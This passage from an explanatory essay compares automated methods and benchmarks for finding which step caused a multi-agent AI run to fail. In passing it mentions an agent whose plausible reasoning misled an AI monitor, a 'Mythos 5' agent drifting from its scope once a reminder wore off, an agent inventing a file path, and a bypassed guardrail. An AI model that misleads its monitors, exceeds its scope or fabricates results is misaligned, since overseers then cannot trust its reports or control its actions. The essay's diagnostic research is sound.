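Scores vary greatly between benchmarks. DeFA found the step containing the error in 76% to 80% of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, whose builders planted the errors. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones, and they leave less doubt about the right label. On another benchmark, TraceElephant, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B and found the exact step in 35.7% of one set of runs and 23.2% of the other.

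A common cause of errors is "downstream contamination". In one failed run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts look worse than the original click, so a system that judges each step separately tends to blame one of them instead of the click. An agent's later confusion could similarly hide a tool fault that returned a plausible but wrong value.

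### How FALAT works

FALAT, published in June 2026, has four stages, and a language model makes the judgements in each:

1. It describes how the task should have gone, using the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between. It then summarises the run at several levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.
2. It labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may continue an earlier error, correct it, introduce a new one or have no connection with it. Steps whose effects never reached the final answer drop out.
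3. It keeps the three strongest candidates. For each, it judges whether the step introduced the error and whether correcting it would have produced the right answer. The earliest step that passes becomes the provisional cause.
4. It compares that step with up to two neighbours on either side, argues for and against each, and replaces the first choice if a neighbour fits better.

Keeping the agent's reasoning out of the first stage is sensible, since plausible reasoning misled the AI monitor that reviewed the Mythos 5 run. The third stage is riskier for joint failures because a "step" in FALAT includes both the agent's action and the tool's reply, and correcting either one counts. In the refund example, replacing the timeout with a confirmation would have prevented the second payment. The first refund request, which comes before the resend, could therefore qualify as the decisive step, and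 FALAT might blame the agent for it even though only the resend was a mistake.

The last stage also assigns roles to steps. A "root cause" introduces the decisive error independently, while a "contributing" step affects the run but isn't enough by itself to cause the failure. In the double refund, neither the timed-out request nor the resend was enough by itself, so both would count as contributing and there might be no root cause to report. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be imprecise when errors interact.

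### How DeFA works

DeFA, published in October 2026, first builds a graph of the whole run. Some links come from the system's conventions, such as the link between a tool request and its result. Others record that a later step used information from an earlier one. A model then reads the run one segment at a time, with summaries of the rest, and lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements. A second graph traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it.

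In the final stage, a model checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at each candidate step, and whether the task would have succeeded if the agent had taken it and the run had continued from there. If several steps pass both checks, the model chooses the one that explains the failure most directly and has the best evidence.

Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many films two rankings share. One agent retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*, a second left the film out of its comparison, and the final answer was five instead of six. The retrieval was correct and the last step only repeated the count, so DeFA identified the comparison as the source of the error, as the human experts had.

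DeFA suits the refund example better than FALAT because it checks whether the agent had a feasible alternative. The agent had no better option at the first request, but it could have checked the status before resending. Whether an alternative was feasible doesn't settle whether the agent should have taken it, as the airline agents in SSCBench showed. Because DeFA's answer must be a step by an agent, its finding again omits the lost confirmation.

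DeFA goes wrong most often when it makes its final choice among candidate steps. With GLM-5.2, the labelled step was among the final candidates in 83.2% of runs, but DeFA chose it in only 52.7%. Nearly two thirds of the misses therefore came from choosing a different candidate. In a joint failure, that candidate may also be a cause.

Both systems have a model predict what would have happened instead of rerunning the agent, but agents' reactions to a correction can be hard to predict. For example, a model that only read the transcript would have had little basis for predicting how quickly the reminder about scope lost its effect on Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays.

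### The first unrecoverable step

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first unrecoverable failure instead of the earliest decisive error. Its annotators marked every failure in 170 runs and then chose the earliest one from which the agent didn't recover. In one run, the Who&When label marks a failure the system overcame by switching to a different agent. *AgentRx* places the critical failure later, where an agent invented a file path.

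This rule avoids blaming early mistakes that did no lasting damage, but the paper words it in two ways that can give different answers in a joint failure. One version labels the first failure that nobody could have recovered from, and the other labels the first failure that this agent didn't recover from. In the refund example, the timeout was recoverable because a status check would have settled the matter, so the first version puts the label on the resend. The second puts it on the timeout, since the agent didn't recover from it.

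The critical step also gets exactly one of nine categories. One is "System Failure", for connection problems such as an unreachable service, and another is "Misinterpretation of Tool Output". The double refund involves both. But the benchmark keeps the full list of failures in each run, which is more useful to an investigator than the single category.

AgentRx automates the diagnosis by generating checks from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent reports 11 T-shirt options, a check recounts them in the tool's reply. A model then uses the log of violations to identify the critical step and category. AgentRx finds the exact step in about 36% to 82% of runs, depending on the type of task. The 82% figure comes from incident-management runs with a median length of three steps.

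Barke and colleagues also describe a case in which the checks misled the model. A database query failed because of a problem with the service, but most of the listed violations concerned how the agent had made the query, which pointed to the wrong kind of failure. An investigator who received only the diagnosis would have tried to fix the agent.

### When experts disagree

Low scores don't always mean bad diagnoses, because people disagree about the labels. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, three annotators labeled cases independently. Their agreement score was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the finished labels don't show which cases were hard.

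*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to preserve experts' disagreement about which steps caused a failure. Three experts separately marked every step that they thought had led to the failure in each of 289 runs, and wrote down what the agent should have done. They disagreed about the step in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they expected different strategies, such as searching the web first or writing code first. The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them, so several can count as valid answers.

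When the researchers sampled several answers from a model, the answers included many of the experts' different views. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks, rather than the models, were largely to blame for the poor scores. This is persuasive where experts disagree about strategy, but it explains less of DeFA's drop on long runs, unless the labels for those runs are also much less reliable.

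If all three experts mark one step and only one marks another, the first ranks higher because it is the more obvious mistake, but it isn't necessarily the greater or only cause. Determining that requires testing what would have happened without each factor.

### What models encode but leave out of their answers

A model might also have information about the failing step that it doesn't use in its answer. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap" and tested for it in seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to recognise the labelled step. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts.

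They then tried to use this information by "grafting", which meant identifying parts of the model that tend to focus on the failing step and connecting them to the parts that shape the answer. Grafting raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short runs to 30.2%. In all seven models, it was better than the best prompt at finding the exact step on both the short and long runs.

"Knows" may be too strong a word. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the prompts included none, so it may have learned the experts' labelling habits as well as information about the failure. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, but the researchers also used labels to choose which parts to connect. They had no access to the internal activations of frontier models, so the size of any such gap in those models is unknown. Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss joint failures,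 because it would reproduce labels that each name a single step.

### Planted faults and the missing half of the experiment

*When Agentic Executions Fail* bases its benchmark labels on experiments rather than opinion. It runs five multi-agent applications first without a fault and then with one of ten kinds of fault, keeping the model and input the same within each pair. The benchmark contains 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones, with a hidden record of each fault's type and, in most cases, its location.

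The researchers separate runtime faults, which they cause from outside, from errors in the model's own reasoning. They know which tool replies are corrupt because they corrupted them. Models still find these faults hard to diagnose. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the faulty component in 31% of the cases that had one, and both the type and the component in 22%.

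Performance depended on whether the fault left an obvious sign. Each of the five models listed an outright tool failure among its three best guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases. But when a guardrail let through a forbidden request, no model listed that fault among its top three in more than one of 25 cases, because a false "pass" looks like a real one. Giving a model the fault-free run for comparison helped with some faults, such as oversized replies, but not with bypassed guardrails.

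The labels identify faults well, but they don't show when a fault and an agent's poor decision jointly caused a failure. A run with a corrupted reply is labeled "output corruption" whether the agent caught the error, had no chance to catch it, or ignored plain evidence of it. The label also doesn't show whether the fault was necessary for a bad result, since the agent might have made the same mistake in the clean run.

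In terms of the four-cell refund table, the benchmark compares runs with and without a fault but never changes the agent's decision rule, so it can't show whether a more careful agent would have coped with the fault. Who&When, by contrast, labels agents' mistakes in failed runs but never removes a tool fault to see its effect. Some datasets also drop failures that infrastructure alone caused, which makes the labels for agent errors cleaner but leaves no infrastructure-only failures to distinguish from them.

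### What a benchmark for joint failures would need

A benchmark for joint failures should vary both the tool fault and the agent's decision. For each task, its builders would run a careful and a poor decision rule, each with and without the fault, and record how often harm follows. They could then use these runs to label each case by whether the fault was necessary for the harm, the decision was necessary, both were, or either was enough. With 100 tasks and 50 runs for each of the four combinations, this would take 20,000 runs, fewer than Li's study of repeated actions used. Fifty runs are enough to distinguish a harm rate of 4% from one of 81%, but not from one of 2%.

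Apart from the planted fault, the test environment has to work. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accepts a test only if a reference solution passes and doing nothing fails, and it uses a separate agent to look for missing requirements and shortcuts. It then checks whether an agent's error recurs in at least three related tasks with different data or formats. If the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, it is treated as the agent's behaviour and not a quirk of one task. A joint-failure benchmark could use the same method to confirm that a "poor decision rule" is a stable tendency, though recurrence alone wouldn't show that the tendency caused a particular loss.

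Scoring would have to allow several causes. Suppose that in 100 double refunds, a system identifies the timeout as the cause 60 times and the resend 40 times, but never both. It scores 60% if the benchmark accepts only the earlier cause, the timeout, and 40% if it accepts only the later one, the resend. It scores 100% if either answer counts, and zero if it must name both. The last score is the most informative for an investigator, because each answer omits a cause that needs fixing.

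Replaying a run can't show how good a decision was, so people would have to judge that against a stated standard. The benchmark should publish the judgements they each made before any discussion. It should also include poor decisions that did no harm and reasonable ones that did, because otherwise a system could score well by calling a decision poor whenever the outcome was bad. The benchmark should also accept "cannot tell", which is the correct answer when the trajectory lacks the evidence, as it does for the bug behind the overdraft.

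### What to trust these systems with

Today's systems are useful for deciding where to look first. They can find explicit tool errors, check an agent's claims against the tool's replies, and suggest a few suspicious steps in a long log. An investigator should still read well beyond the suggested steps, because on the long runs in Who&When, FALAT's answer was within five steps of the labeled step at most 53% of the time.

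Automated diagnoses can also help with repairs, where an imperfect diagnosis may still be worth acting on. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve written instructions for spreadsheet agents, the agents' success rate on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original method of analysing failures. A repair team can test a wrong suggestion and discard it, but a party that has to pay because of a wrong finding can't.

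Totals across many diagnoses may be more reliable than single diagnoses. All three original methods in Who&When correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made decisive errors most often, despite their poor accuracy on individual runs. But totals won't correct a consistent bias, such as regularly blaming late symptoms, so someone should check a sample by hand.

A single answer from an automated attribution system is weak evidence. *When Agentic Executions Fail* reports that 48% of DeepSeek-v4-pro's first choices changed when the test was repeated, although its overall accuracy moved by less than a point. Asking several times and using different models gives a better list of possible causes. Agreement among the answers is only modest support, because they may all identify the same conspicuous symptom.

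Investigators should not rely on any current system to rule out a factor or to decide that it was the only cause. When a system reports no fault, that is weak evidence against a silent one, and identifying the agent's mistake does not show whether a tool fault was also necessary. For the double refund, a system might reasonably suggest the timeout and the resend as places to start. The investigator would still have to get the payment service's log, which the system did not have, and replay the run with each factor corrected.
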